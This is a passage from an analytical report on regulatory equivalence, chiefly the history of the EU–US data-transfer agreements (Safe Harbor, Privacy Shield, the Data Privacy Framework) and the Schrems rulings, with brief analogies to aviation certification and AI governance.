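Defenders of mutual reliance can point to an excellent safety record. In his letter introducing the findings, Hart cited a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. One passenger had died on a US airline in more than ten years. Reliance also saves scarce expertise. If EASA's 20 experts worked full-time on the MAX for 20 months, their review took about 33 person-years, and no authority could do that much work on every foreign design.

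The record is good evidence that the system as a whole works, but weaker evidence that validating authorities check enough, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also keep the accident rate down. An average across all airliners can also hide a dangerous new model. Suppose a model makes 500,000 flights in its first two years and two of them crash. Its crash rate is 10 to 12 times Hart's average, but the two crashes barely change a worldwide figure based on many millions of flights.

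Aviation's success comes partly from learning quickly after accidents. Divers recovered Lion Air's flight data recorder on 1 November 2018, and six days later Boeing warned airlines that a faulty sensor could cause the plane's nose to pitch down. The warning did not prevent the second crash, because the remedy depended on pilots reacting as Boeing had assumed.

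## Safe Harbor: the first EU–US data agreement and why it fell

A wrong equivalence judgment about personal data can survive for a long time because the harm, unlike an airliner crash, is easy to miss. When an intelligence agency copies somebody's emails, usually neither that person nor the regulator who allowed the emails to leave the country finds out. Safe Harbor, the EU's first adequacy decision for data sent to the United States, lasted from July 2000 until October 2015, when the Court of Justice ended it in *Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), usually called Schrems I.

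### Article 25 and the Commission's decision

Before the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law was the Data Protection Directive of 1995. Under its Article 25, companies could normally send personal data to a country outside the EU only if that country ensured "an adequate level of protection". The directive did not define "adequate", but it required an assessment of all the circumstances of a transfer, including the country's laws and the professional rules and security measures followed there. The European Commission could find a country's protection adequate because of its domestic law or international commitments, and that finding bound every member state.

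The United States was an awkward case because it had no general privacy law. The US Department of Commerce therefore drew up seven privacy principles that companies could choose to follow. Bot (2015), in *Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner*, an advisory opinion written for the Court, describes what they required of a company:

- **Notice:** tell people why it collects their data and what kinds of third parties receive it.
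- **Choice:** let people opt out of disclosure to third parties and of incompatible new uses, and ask for explicit consent if the data are sensitive.
- **Onward transfer:** apply notice and choice before passing data on.
- **Security:** take reasonable precautions against loss and misuse.
- **Data integrity:** take reasonable steps to keep data accurate, complete and current.
- **Access:** let people see their data and correct errors.
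- **Enforcement:** provide a way to pursue complaints, with consequences for breaking the rules.

Most of the Safe Harbor principles had close counterparts in the directive, which also gave people a right to see and correct their data. The match was weakest on choice. The directive prohibited using data in ways incompatible with the purpose it was collected for, while the American principles generally allowed this unless the person objected.

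The European Parliament doubted that this was enough. On 5 July 2000 it adopted a critical resolution by 279 votes to 259, with 22 abstentions (Agence Europe, 2000). The Commission adopted Decision 2000/520 three weeks later. The decision, published as *The adequacy of the protection provided by the Safe Harbor Privacy Principles*, has only six articles. Most of the substance is in the annexes, nearly all of which US officials wrote.

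A company certified itself by having a corporate officer send the Department of Commerce a letter declaring that it followed the principles. The company counted as providing adequate protection from that date, and had to renew the declaration every year. It also had to publish its commitment, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not enforce European privacy law but could pursue a company for deceiving consumers by breaking a public promise. Banks and telecommunications companies could not join because they were outside the FTC's authority.

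OpenAI's 2025 proposal to California had a similar starting point, but under Safe Harbor an American agency could at least punish companies that broke their promises.

### The national security exception

The principles applied to companies but not to the US government. According to the first annex, a company could depart from them "to the extent necessary to meet national security, public interest, or law enforcement requirements". It could also depart from them where US law imposed a conflicting duty or explicitly authorised the conduct. Another annex confirmed that American companies had to obey US law whether or not they had joined Safe Harbor.

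Suppose a social network in Dublin sends a user's messages to its parent company in California, which has certified itself under Safe Harbor and promised to let users opt out of disclosure to third parties. A US intelligence agency then orders the parent to hand over the messages. The parent must obey, and doing so doesn't break its promise because Safe Harbor has an exception for national security, so the FTC has no case against it. The private body that hears customers' complaints about the company has no authority over the agency.

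A crosswalk between the two sets of rules would probably have shown a match here as well, because the directive also allowed member states to restrict privacy rights where necessary for national security. Few governments would sign a privacy agreement without such an exception. The important differences were in the laws behind the exceptions, which determined how much data an agency could demand, who had to approve the demand, and whether the person affected could challenge it. The Commission's decision contained no findings on any of these points.

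### How well companies kept their promises

The European Commission reviewed the scheme in 2002 and found that a substantial number of companies were less open about their privacy policies than it expected. Its second review, *The implementation of Commission Decision 520/2000/EC* (2004), came to similar conclusions. University researchers working for the Commission read the privacy policies of a tenth of the roughly 400 members. Relatively few had published policies that reflected all seven principles. Some had no visible statement that they followed the principles, so the FTC could not punish them for breaking a promise they had never published.

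Nobody audited what the companies did with the data, since the Commission had no power to require an audit. The Commission suggested that the absence of complaints might be some indication of compliance, but this was weak evidence because people cannot complain about misuse they don't know of. About 73% of members had agreed to cooperate with a panel of European data protection authorities, but nobody had ever brought the panel a case.

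The most thorough count came from outside government. *The US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2008), a study for the consultancy Galexia, checked all 1,597 entries on the Department of Commerce's list as of 17 October 2008. Removing duplicates, lapsed certifications and a few companies that collected no European data left 1,109 current members. Connolly tested these mainly on the enforcement principle, checking whether Europeans could find a privacy policy that mentioned Safe Harbor and an affordable, independent body to hear their complaints. Only 348 companies (31%) passed, and Connolly did not test the other six principles.

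The arithmetic behind the 348 is correct, but two of the tests are debatable. Connolly removed 107 companies because their chosen dispute service cost too much, and another 151 because people needed a password or had to contact the company to read its policy. Without those tests, at most 606 companies (348 + 107 + 151) would have passed, still only 55%. Connolly had good grounds for both tests. The scheme's own rules required affordable complaints procedures, but the more popular of the two expensive services charged a $950 fee plus at least $120 an hour for a minimum of four hours, or at least $1,430 per case.

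The study also found that only 54 of the 1,597 entries met the basic requirements and covered every category of data. This figure is more alarming but less useful, because the 1,597 include the duplicates and lapsed members, and a company that imports only its employees' records has no reason to certify anything else.

Connolly also found 206 companies that falsely claimed to be current members, and by September 2013 the number had risen to 427. Connolly (2013), in *EU/US Safe Harbor*, told a European Parliament inquiry that one in seven public claims of membership was a lie. The Department of Commerce listed 3,246 current members that month, so the rate would be closer to one in nine (427 of 3,673), although its list had overstated membership in 2008. The number of false claims had doubled, but on either figure their share had probably fallen. More than 90% of members now had a public privacy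 policy, which was also an improvement.

The FTC was slow to act. According to the European Commission's *The Functioning of the Safe Harbour from the Perspective of EU Citizens* (2013), the FTC received no complaints in the scheme's first ten years and eventually began looking for violations during its other privacy investigations. Between 2009 and 2012 it brought ten cases, most of them against companies that had let their certification lapse but still claimed to be members. The cases against Google, Facebook and Myspace were more substantial and led to orders that included 20 years of privacy audits. The private dispute services had never referred a company to the FTC, and the Commission knew of no European authority that had used its power to suspend transfers to a certified company.

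These studies relied mostly on published policies, so they cannot show how many companies misused data. They do show that many companies had not taken the easiest step, which was to write down what they had promised. In 2013 the Commission still believed that most members applied the principles, but it had no audits to support this.

### Why the Commission kept the scheme in 2013

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data held by large American internet companies. All the companies involved appeared to be Safe Harbor members, and the Commission concluded that Safe Harbor had become "one of the conduits" through which US intelligence reached European data. It also found that Europeans could not challenge this collection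 in court, or see or delete the data the agencies held.

The European Commission set out its options in *Rebuilding Trust in EU-US Data Flows* (November 2013). It could leave Safe Harbor alone, strengthen it, or suspend or revoke it. The Commission wrote that the current implementation "cannot be maintained", but that revocation would harm member companies in both the EU and the United States. It chose to strengthen the scheme and wanted remedies identified by the summer of 2014.

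Ending Safe Harbor would have harmed companies. Many of its 3,246 members had built their business around the scheme, and the Commission thought that some, such as MasterCard, which deals with thousands of banks, could not easily replace it. The Commission also cited a study for the US Chamber of Commerce that put the possible loss at 0.8% to 1.3% of EU GDP. But that estimate assumed that companies would also lose two other legal routes for transfers, so it is little guide to the effect of ending Safe Harbor alone.

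A practical argument also favored delay. If the Commission had revoked the decision, many companies would have switched to contracts in which the American recipient promises to protect the data, and a contract doesn't bind the NSA either. Revocation might have caused considerable disruption without keeping much data from US intelligence.

Even so, the directive did not provide for using an adequacy decision this way. Under Article 25, adequacy depended on how well data were protected, not on the consequences of finding that protection inadequate. Concern for member companies could justify giving them time to adapt, but not leaving in place, with no fixed end date, a finding that the Commission itself had good reason to doubt. Safe Harbor was still in force when the Court ruled almost two years later.

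### The complaint about Facebook

Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner on 25 June 2013. Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending European users' data to servers in the United States, and Schrems argued that American law and practice did not protect the data from surveillance.

The Irish commissioner refused to investigate Schrems's complaint that the European Commission's adequacy decision was wrong. He saw no evidence that the NSA had obtained Schrems's own data. He also considered himself bound by the decision, because Irish law required him to settle any question of adequacy in accordance with it.

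Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which accepted that the surveillance served legitimate purposes, including counter-terrorism, but found a "significant over-reach" by the NSA and other agencies. It then asked the EU Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision absolutely bound the commissioner. The High Court had not directly asked whether the decision was valid, but the EU court chose to answer that too.

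### What the Court required

The Court first held that an adequacy decision binds national data protection authorities until the Court strikes it down, so they cannot declare the foreign country inadequate themselves (paragraphs 51 and 52). But they must still examine a complaint about the decision independently and with due diligence (paragraphs 53 to 63). If the authority rejects the complaint, the person can go to a national court. If it agrees with the complaint, it must be able to go to court itself. A national court that shares the doubts must refer the question to the Court of Justice, which alone can invalidate the decision (paragraphs 61 to 65). This gave anyone whose data might be transferred a way to bring new facts before the Court when the Commission was reluctant to act on them.

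Paragraph 73 of the judgment sets out the test of adequacy. The foreign country must "in fact" ensure, through its domestic law or international commitments, protection "essentially equivalent" to that guaranteed in the EU, though it need not be identical. The Court reasoned that without such a test, a company could escape European law by moving the data abroad for processing.

The test requires a country's legal order to ensure protection, and paragraph 74 requires the means of protection to be effective in practice, even if they differ from European ones. A country whose intelligence agencies rarely look at foreigners' data would still fail if no law or treaty prevented them from doing so, because its legal order would not ensure that the practice continued. A country with excellent laws would also fail if its privacy regulator never investigated anybody.

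The Commission therefore has to assess both the content of the foreign rules and "the practice designed to ensure compliance" with them (paragraph 75). This is much more demanding than comparing texts. The Court asked whether the country had institutions that could detect and stop privacy violations. It did not ask the Commission to compare outcomes by counting violations in each country, which would be nearly impossible when they are secret.

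Protection can also change, so paragraph 76 requires the Commission to check periodically whether its finding is still justified in fact and in law, and to check whenever evidence raises a doubt. A court judging the decision must take account of events since its adoption (paragraph 77). The Court also said it would review such decisions strictly, because they concern a fundamental right and affect so many people (paragraph 78). The Commission could therefore no longer expect the judges to defer to it on a difficult question of foreign law.

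### Why the decision was invalid

The Court accepted in paragraph 81 that a foreign country could use self-certification, provided that there were effective ways to detect and punish violations. A government that let AI developers declare their own compliance would need the same, and detecting violations would probably be harder than punishing them.

Article 25 required a finding that the United States ensured adequate protection. The Court's main objection was that the Commission had found only that the Safe Harbor principles did so. Those principles did not bind US public authorities (paragraph 82), and companies had to disregard them "without limitation" where they conflicted with national security or other legal requirements (paragraph 86).

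The decision neither found that American law limited the resulting interference with people's rights nor mentioned effective legal protection against it (paragraphs 88 and 89). The FTC could hear only commercial disputes. The Court added that the Commission's own 2013 communications supported this analysis (paragraph 90).

In paragraphs 97 and 98, the Court found that the Commission had not stated that the United States "in fact 'ensures'" adequate protection through its domestic law or international commitments. The Court therefore held Article 1 of the decision invalid "without there being any need to examine the content of the safe harbour principles", so the work of matching the seven principles with European concepts had no bearing on the result.

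The second ground concerned Article 3, which let national authorities suspend transfers to a certified company only under strict conditions. One route required a substantial likelihood that the company was violating the principles, an imminent risk of grave harm, and reason to believe that the American enforcement body would not act in time. Those conditions dealt with misconduct by companies, so they did not help somebody like Schrems, who objected to US law. The Court held that the Commission had no power to restrict the authorities in this way (paragraphs 102 to 104). Because the two invalid articles could not be separated from the rest, the Court struck down the whole decision.

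### What the Court left undecided about US law

Strictly speaking, the Court decided that the Commission had never made the finding that the directive required. The Commission's Safe Harbor decision would therefore have been invalid even if American surveillance law had been exemplary. The Court did not rule that American law failed the "essentially equivalent" test. It also made no findings of its own about how PRISM worked, relying instead on information about surveillance from the Irish High Court and the Commission.

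The Commission's decision did not state that the United States ensured adequate protection, but adding that statement would not have saved it, because the Court required the Commission to give reasons (paragraph 96). The Court also indicated which laws would fail. Paragraph 93 gives the example of a law that allows the storage of data on everybody whose information has gone from the EU to the United States. Under paragraph 94, a law that gives public authorities generalised access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy. Under paragraph 95, a law that offers no legal remedy for obtaining, correcting or deleting one's data fails to respect the essence of the right to judicial protection.

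The judges seem to have doubted American law, but the Court left the Commission free to examine that law and reach a reasoned conclusion. The Commission tried to do so in 2016 with Privacy Shield, which replaced Safe Harbor.

### Did Europe apply the same standard to itself?

Critics of the ruling objected that the EU was holding the United States to a standard it did not apply to its own members' intelligence services. The European Commission acknowledged in 2013 that, under the EU treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. German law mainly determines what German intelligence may do with a German's messages on a server in Frankfurt. If those messages move to California, an EU institution has to decide whether American intelligence law meets a European standard.

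The Court compared the protection that the United States must provide "in fact" with the protection that EU law guarantees. It did not examine how much data French or British agencies collected. If they collected as freely as the NSA, the United States could have failed a test that some member states would also have failed. This resembles the objection about Australian salmon, that an importer may demand more protection than it achieves itself.

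The best reply is that the Court had already applied the same standard to the EU's own legislation. In 2014 it struck down a directive that required telecommunications companies to keep records of everybody's communications, and it took much of its reasoning in Schrems I from that ruling. At home, Europeans could also challenge surveillance in national courts and then at the European Court of Human Rights, whereas the Commission had found that American safeguards mostly covered US citizens and residents. Ireland's High Court considered that indiscriminate access to people's communications would violate the Irish constitution.

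This answers the charge that the judges invented a special rule for Americans. It is less convincing about how much surveillance took place, because a right to sue in Strasbourg does not prove that European agencies collected less data. But whatever those agencies did, a transfer to the United States would not have been harmless, because it exposed people to American surveillance in addition to any at home.

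The Court reduced the inconsistency in October 2020, when it ruled that EU law applies to a member state's orders requiring telecommunications companies to pass customers' data to its security agencies, and that such orders may not be general and indiscriminate. Interception that an agency carries out itself, without placing any duty on a company, remains a matter for national law and the Strasbourg court.

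## Privacy Shield: official assurances in place of legal limits

Schrems I ended Safe Harbor because the European Commission had approved a set of company promises without finding that American law limited what the government could do with the data. The Commission had been negotiating improvements with US officials since 2014, and the ruling made the talks more urgent. On 12 July 2016 the Commission adopted a new adequacy decision, 2016/1250, for the EU–US Privacy Shield. This time it examined American surveillance law at length and concluded that the United States met the "essentially equivalent" test. The Court of Justice struck down that decision four years later in Schrems II.

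### What the new decision added

Companies still certified themselves, but to stricter principles. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 12.7.2016* (2016), a company could no longer use data for an incompatible purpose just because the person had not objected. It also could not keep data in identifiable form once the data no longer served their purpose. But the national security exception kept its Safe Harbor wording, so the Commission needed evidence that American law kept the exception narrow. It relied on four additions.

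The first was a set of letters from US officials, which the Commission annexed to its decision. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, wrote that the agencies did not engage in "indiscriminate surveillance of anyone, including ordinary European citizens" and that their interception affected only a fraction of internet communications. The package also included a promise that the United States "takes these commitments seriously", as the Federal Register's *Privacy Shield Framework* (2016) records.

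Many of the assurances described Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), an order President Obama had issued in January 2014. It required the agencies to make interception "as tailored as feasible" and to respect the privacy of foreigners as well as Americans. They could collect communications in bulk, without naming a target, only when technical or operational reasons ruled out targeted collection. They could use the results for only six purposes, such as countering terrorism and espionage. The directive bound the agencies and would survive a change of president, but a later president could revoke it. A voluntary AI safety framework has a similar weakness, because the developer that wrote it can change it.

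The third addition was the Privacy Shield Ombudsperson, a senior State Department official who would handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. A person in Vienna could complain through an Austrian authority without any evidence that an agency had read her messages. The Ombudsperson would ask other oversight bodies to investigate, then confirm that the agencies had either obeyed US law or corrected any violation, without saying which or whether she had been under surveillance.

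The two sides would review the scheme together every year. The Commission promised to begin suspending or repealing its decision if American authorities broke their commitments or the Ombudsperson failed to answer complaints properly.

### What the annual reviews found

The first review took place in Washington in September 2017. More than 2,400 companies had joined, and a team of ten at the US Department of Commerce was checking applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2017). Most applicants had to supply more information or change their privacy policies before they could join. This was an improvement on Safe Harbor, some of whose members had published no privacy commitment. The Commission found that protection was still adequate but made ten recommendations.

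At the second review, in October 2018, the Ombudsperson's post still had only an acting official, and the Commission asked for a permanent nominee by the end of February 2019. The Senate confirmed Keith Krach in June 2019. Inside Global Tech's *Privacy Shield Ombudsperson Confirmed by the Senate* (2019) explains that handling complaints about surveillance was one part of his job as Under Secretary for Economic Growth, Energy and the Environment.

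The European Commission's *Third annual review of the functioning of the EU-U.S. Privacy Shield* (2019) again confirmed the adequacy finding, nine months before the Court rejected it. By then the scheme had more than 5,000 members. The Department of Commerce had begun checking 30 companies a month, and at that rate it would need about 14 years to check every member once. The checks mostly covered formalities, such as whether a privacy policy was online. The FTC had concluded seven cases in the past year, all involving false claims of membership, and it would not share meaningful information about its continuing investigations.

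The Ombudsperson had received one complaint, through Croatia's data protection authority, and it was inadmissible because it concerned events before Privacy Shield existed. The Commission took the handling of it as an important sign that the mechanism could work. That was a generous reading, because the case had tested how a complaint was passed from Zagreb to Washington but not whether the Ombudsperson could make an intelligence agency correct anything.

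The reviews were best suited to checking whether the United States was keeping its promises. In 2019, for example, American officials confirmed that PPD-28 remained in full force. But even perfect compliance would not have established whether those promises amounted to equivalent protection.

The European Parliament had already concluded that they did not. In July 2018 it voted by 303 to 223, with 29 abstentions, to call on the Commission to suspend Privacy Shield unless the United States complied fully by 1 September. Parliament's *Adequacy of the protection afforded by the EU-US Privacy Shield* (2018) summarises its objections. Members found the Ombudsperson neither independent nor powerful enough, regretted that no court reviewed some of the surveillance, and warned of a growing risk that the Court would invalidate the decision. They also noted that Facebook, a member of the scheme, had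 confirmed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly used the data of 2.7 million EU citizens.

Only the Commission or the Court could suspend the scheme, not the Parliament, as the National Law Review's *European Parliament Sets a Deadline for Reforming Privacy Shield* (2018) noted. The Commission let the deadline pass.

### How the second case reached the Court

After Schrems I, Ireland's data protection commissioner reopened Maximillian Schrems's complaint about Facebook. The company explained that it sent much of its data to the United States under standard contractual clauses, which are model contract terms, approved by the Commission, under which the recipient promises to protect the data. Schrems replied that American law still required Facebook to hand data to the intelligence agencies.

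The commissioner provisionally agreed and asked the Irish High Court to send the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Her case challenged only the clauses, and she brought it six weeks before the Commission adopted Privacy Shield. But Facebook argued that the Commission's new finding about American law bound her, so the Court of Justice examined that finding too. It ruled on 16 July 2020 in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems*.

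### Surveillance powers and the proportionality test

Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law may limit the right to privacy only as far as is strictly necessary. The Court requires a law that permits surveillance to define the limits itself, in clear and precise rules with minimum safeguards (paragraphs 175 and 176). It applied this proportionality test to two American surveillance powers.

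Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies target foreigners outside the United States with the help of American companies. It is the legal basis for PRISM, the programme that Edward Snowden's documents described. It also covers Upstream, under which telecommunications companies let the NSA copy and filter traffic on the internet's main cables.

Suppose an NSA analyst believes that a Viennese engineer is discussing missile parts by email. The agency makes the engineer's address a "selector" and collects messages to and from it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has approved that year's programme and its general procedures, but it has not seen the engineer's name. Two senior NSA analysts, rather than the court, decide whether he is a proper target.

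The Commission considered this equivalent because selectors made the collection targeted and PPD-28 restrained it further. It conceded that the directive did not use European legal terms, but thought its principles "capture the essence of the principles of necessity and proportionality". It also cited statistics showing that there were few targets compared with the flow of data on the internet.

The Court rejected this for two reasons. Section 702 did not limit the surveillance power or provide guarantees for foreigners who might become targets (paragraph 180). PPD-28 contained limits, but the US government had told the Court that nobody could enforce them against the authorities in court (paragraph 181). The GDPR required the Commission to consider whether people had "effective and enforceable" rights.

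The other power came from Executive Order 12333, a 1981 presidential order. The Irish High Court had found that it let the NSA tap undersea cables to collect data on its way to the United States, and that no statute governed this. The Commission again relied on PPD-28 and on the intelligence office's assurance that bulk collection was neither "mass" nor "indiscriminate".

The Commission had obtained the same office's letter as evidence of restraint, but the Court quoted another passage from it in striking down the Commission's decision. According to that passage, PPD-28 allowed bulk collection of "a relatively large volume" of data when the agencies had no identifier for a specific target. No judge reviewed this access, and the Court held that the rules did not define its scope clearly enough (paragraph 183).

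The Commission gave weight to the agencies' practices and assurances, while the Court examined what the law guaranteed, as it had in Schrems I.

### The Ombudsperson and the right to a tribunal

Article 47 of the Charter gives everyone whose rights are violated an effective remedy before an independent and impartial tribunal. The Commission admitted that US courts did not always provide one. The available legal remedies did not cover some surveillance, including that under Executive Order 12333. Where they did apply, courts dismissed claims by people who could not show that the surveillance had affected them, which is hard to do when it is secret. The Commission relied on the Ombudsperson to fill these gaps.

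| Requirement | The Commission's ground for equivalence | The Court's reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The intelligence agencies cannot instruct the Ombudsperson, and the Secretary of State has promised to prevent improper influence. | The Secretary of State appoints the Ombudsperson, who reports to the Secretary and belongs to the State Department. The decision mentions no special protection against dismissal. |
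| Power to bind the agencies | The US government has promised that agencies will correct any violation that an oversight body finds. | Nothing in the decision lets the Ombudsperson issue binding orders, and it mentions no legal safeguards behind the promise that individuals could rely on. |
| A cause of action for individuals | Any European can complain, without evidence of surveillance, and receive a confirmed answer. | People must be able to bring a legal action before an independent court to see, correct or erase their data. The Ombudsperson does not offer this. |

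The Commission had some legal support for treating the Ombudsperson as independent. It cited a 2015 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, which accepts supervision by a body other than a court if that body is independent of the authorities doing the surveillance and has sufficient powers. The Ombudsperson was arguably independent of those authorities. But the Court of Justice was applying the Charter, and it required independence from the executive as a whole. Even an honest under secretary lacks that independence, because an under secretary answers to the Secretary of State.

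The lack of binding powers was a more serious problem, because it would have been a weakness under the Strasbourg standard too. The Ombudsperson depended on bodies such as the agencies' inspectors general, who could investigate thoroughly but only recommend corrections. In 2019 American officials told the Commission that they would report any violation of the Section 702 targeting rules to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which could order an agency to correct it. This safeguard was useful, but it did not cover surveillance under Executive Order 12333.

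The Ombudsperson had one advantage over a court, since a complainant did not have to prove that she had been a target. The Court of Justice did not weigh this against the Ombudsperson's missing powers. It required access to a tribunal, so easier access to a weaker body was not enough.

### What the ruling left companies to do

Privacy Shield lost its legal force on the day of the judgment. The Court saw no need for a transition period because Article 49 of the GDPR still allowed transfers in certain situations, for instance with a person's explicit consent (paragraph 202). These exceptions help a traveller who books a hotel in Chicago, but are much less useful to a company that keeps all its customer records there.

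More than 5,000 companies had belonged to the scheme, and many of their European customers and subsidiaries now needed another legal basis. The law firm Hodgson Russ had mostly advised clients that relied on Privacy Shield, according to its *Department of Commerce Issues White Paper on E.U.-U.S. Data Transfers*. The obvious substitute was the standard contractual clauses, which the Court had upheld.

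The clauses remained valid because the Court read demanding duties into them. Before sending data, the exporter must check, with the recipient's help, whether the destination country's law allows the recipient to keep its promises. If it does not, the exporter must add safeguards to compensate. If no safeguard is good enough, the exporter must stop the transfer. If the exporter continues anyway, the data protection authority must intervene.

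Under Privacy Shield, a company in Lyon that sent salary records to a payroll service in Ohio, for example, only had to confirm that the service was on the Department of Commerce's list. After the ruling, it had to find out whether US intelligence agencies could demand the records and whether the demand would go beyond what is necessary in a democratic society. Encryption with a key kept in Lyon would protect records that were only stored, but the payroll service has to read the salaries to pay them.

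The Commission had made this assessment with years of access to American officials and still got it wrong. Thousands of companies now had to make it with far less information. Assessing each transfer has some merit, because salary records and private messages carry different risks of surveillance. But companies had an obvious interest in finding their own transfers lawful.

### The US government's reply

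To help them, the U.S. Department of Commerce issued a white paper in September 2020, *Information on U.S. Privacy Safeguards Relevant to SCCs* (2020), jointly with the Justice Department and the intelligence director's office. Its first point was that most American companies do not handle data of any interest to intelligence agencies, according to CR-online's *White Paper on Legality of EU-U.S. Data Transfers after Schrems II* (2020).

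The white paper also argued that the Court had not fully analysed Section 702 or Executive Order 12333. The paper focused on how agencies used these powers in practice and dismissed "theoretical possibilities", according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Government issues white paper regarding EU-U.S. personal data transfers*. It listed safeguards and remedies that the Court had not considered.

This criticism has some merit for Section 702. The Court wrote that the section did not indicate "any limitations" on the surveillance power. Yet the Commission's decision had described several: the special court reviewed the targeting procedures, agencies had to report violations to it, and it could modify its authorisation in response. American law also allowed lawsuits for wilful misuse of intercepted data. The Court did not discuss those lawsuits when it reasoned that people had no effective remedy because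 PPD-28 and Executive Order 12333 gave them no enforceable rights.

A fuller analysis would probably not have changed the result. The Commission itself had called the lawsuits limited, and a person who never learns of the surveillance can hardly sue over it. The American reply is weaker still on Executive Order 12333, where the Commission had conceded gaps in redress. Although the NSA may have no interest in most companies' data, the adequacy decision covered every member of the scheme, including Facebook.

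The point about uninteresting data was more useful to a company assessing its own transfers under the standard clauses. But a Commerce official warned that the white paper was not guidance on EU law, according to Access Partnership's *US Department of Commerce Publishes White Paper in Response to Schrems II*.

### The fine against Meta

Meta, Facebook's parent company, continued its transfers for almost three years after the ruling. In May 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined it €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend them. The regulator found that Meta's arrangements "did not address the risks to the fundamental rights and freedoms" of users, according to ITPro's *Meta to fight “unjustified” record $1.3 billion GDPR fine*. The previous record fine under the GDPR was Amazon's €746 million in 2021, Edgar reported for the technology news site DIGIT. Meta said Facebook's European service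 faced no immediate disruption.

Schrems had won twice at the EU's highest court, but the order to stop the data transfers came almost ten years after his first complaint. Companies that had relied on the Commission's decision in good faith lost their legal basis for transfers in a single day.

Meta appealed. The European Data Protection Board had required the Irish regulator to impose the fine, and for years it was unclear whether companies could challenge such Board decisions directly in the EU courts. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice ruled in a WhatsApp case that they could, which allowed Meta's appeal to proceed, according to Newman (2026) in *Meta’s appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling*. Business Recorder (2026) reported that by then the Irish regulator had collected only €17.5 million of the more than €4 billion in fines it had imposed on large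 technology companies since 2020.

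## The current EU–US data agreement: when the facts behind a judgment change

After Schrems II, the European Commission negotiated a third arrangement with the US government. On 10 July 2023 it adopted an adequacy decision for American companies that certify themselves under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The framework had more than 3,700 participants by November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The new safeguards answer many of the Court of Justice's earlier objections, at least on paper. But the Commission relied on American officials being independent of the president, and some no longer are.

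### What the finding rests on

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision EU 2023/1795* (2023) relies mainly on a presidential order and three American bodies.

Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed on 7 October 2022, limits electronic surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate. EU law uses these terms, which were missing from PPD-28.

The order also led to the Data Protection Review Court, which replaced the Ombudsperson. Europeans file complaints in the same way as before, but an intelligence official now investigates them first. Complainants can then ask a panel of three judges to review the result. The judges come from outside the government and can make decisions that bind the agencies, and the attorney general may dismiss them only for reasons such as misconduct. Complainants still aren't told whether they were under surveillance.

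Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to examine how counter-terrorism programmes affect privacy. Biden's order encouraged the board to check whether the intelligence agencies follow the new rules and whether the complaints system works.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the companies' promises, as it did under the two earlier schemes. In recital 58 of its decision, the European Commission wrote that adequate protection in practice requires an independent supervisory authority. In recital 60 it called the FTC independent and noted that the president could remove its five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

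All four can change without any act of the EU:

| What the Commission relied on | Its role in the finding | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14086 | Limits what the intelligence agencies may collect | A president can amend or revoke it. |
| Data Protection Review Court | Decides Europeans' complaints about surveillance | The attorney general can amend its regulation or leave judges' seats empty, and a president can revoke the order behind it. |
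| Oversight board | Checks the agencies and the complaints system | A president can remove members and nominate no successors. |
| FTC | Acts against companies that break their promises | Congress can change its powers, and American courts can strike down the law that protects its members. |

Even if each of these looks fairly secure, the whole may not be. Suppose each has a 90% chance of lasting four years, the longest the GDPR allows between reviews, and adequacy requires all four. If the risks are independent, the chance that all four last is only about 66% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). But the risks are linked, because one president can affect all four, so several of the four may fail at about the same time.

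### The Latombe case and the date of the facts

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the new decision. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025) reports that the General Court dismissed his whole case on 3 September 2025.

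The General Court considered the review court independent enough, partly because of the limits on dismissing its judges. For bulk collection, it accepted review by that court after the surveillance had taken place. But according to King & Spalding's *Framework Intact, For Now* (2025), the General Court confirmed only that American protection was adequate "at the time of adoption", in July 2023. President Trump had been in office for more than seven months when the General Court ruled.

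The legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that this departed from earlier rulings by the Court of Justice. In Schrems I, the Court had said judges must also consider what has happened since the Commission adopted its decision.

The type of case may explain the difference. Latombe brought an action for annulment, which an applicant must normally file within about two months of the decision. The EU courts usually judge such cases by whether the institution acted lawfully on the facts at the time. The two Schrems cases came from an Irish court, which needed to know whether a Commission decision could still govern a pending complaint. It would be odd for a court in 2025 to fault the Commission for failing to foresee dismissals that came eighteen months after its decision. But a ruling on the facts of 2023 does little to help a European whose data are sent to the United States today.

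Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, according to JD Supra's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*. He was still waiting for a ruling in November 2026. Such an appeal concerns only points of law, so the Court could uphold the General Court's judgment without deciding whether American protection is adequate now, unless it finds that the General Court assessed adequacy as of the wrong date.

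### The dismissals and the Supreme Court's ruling

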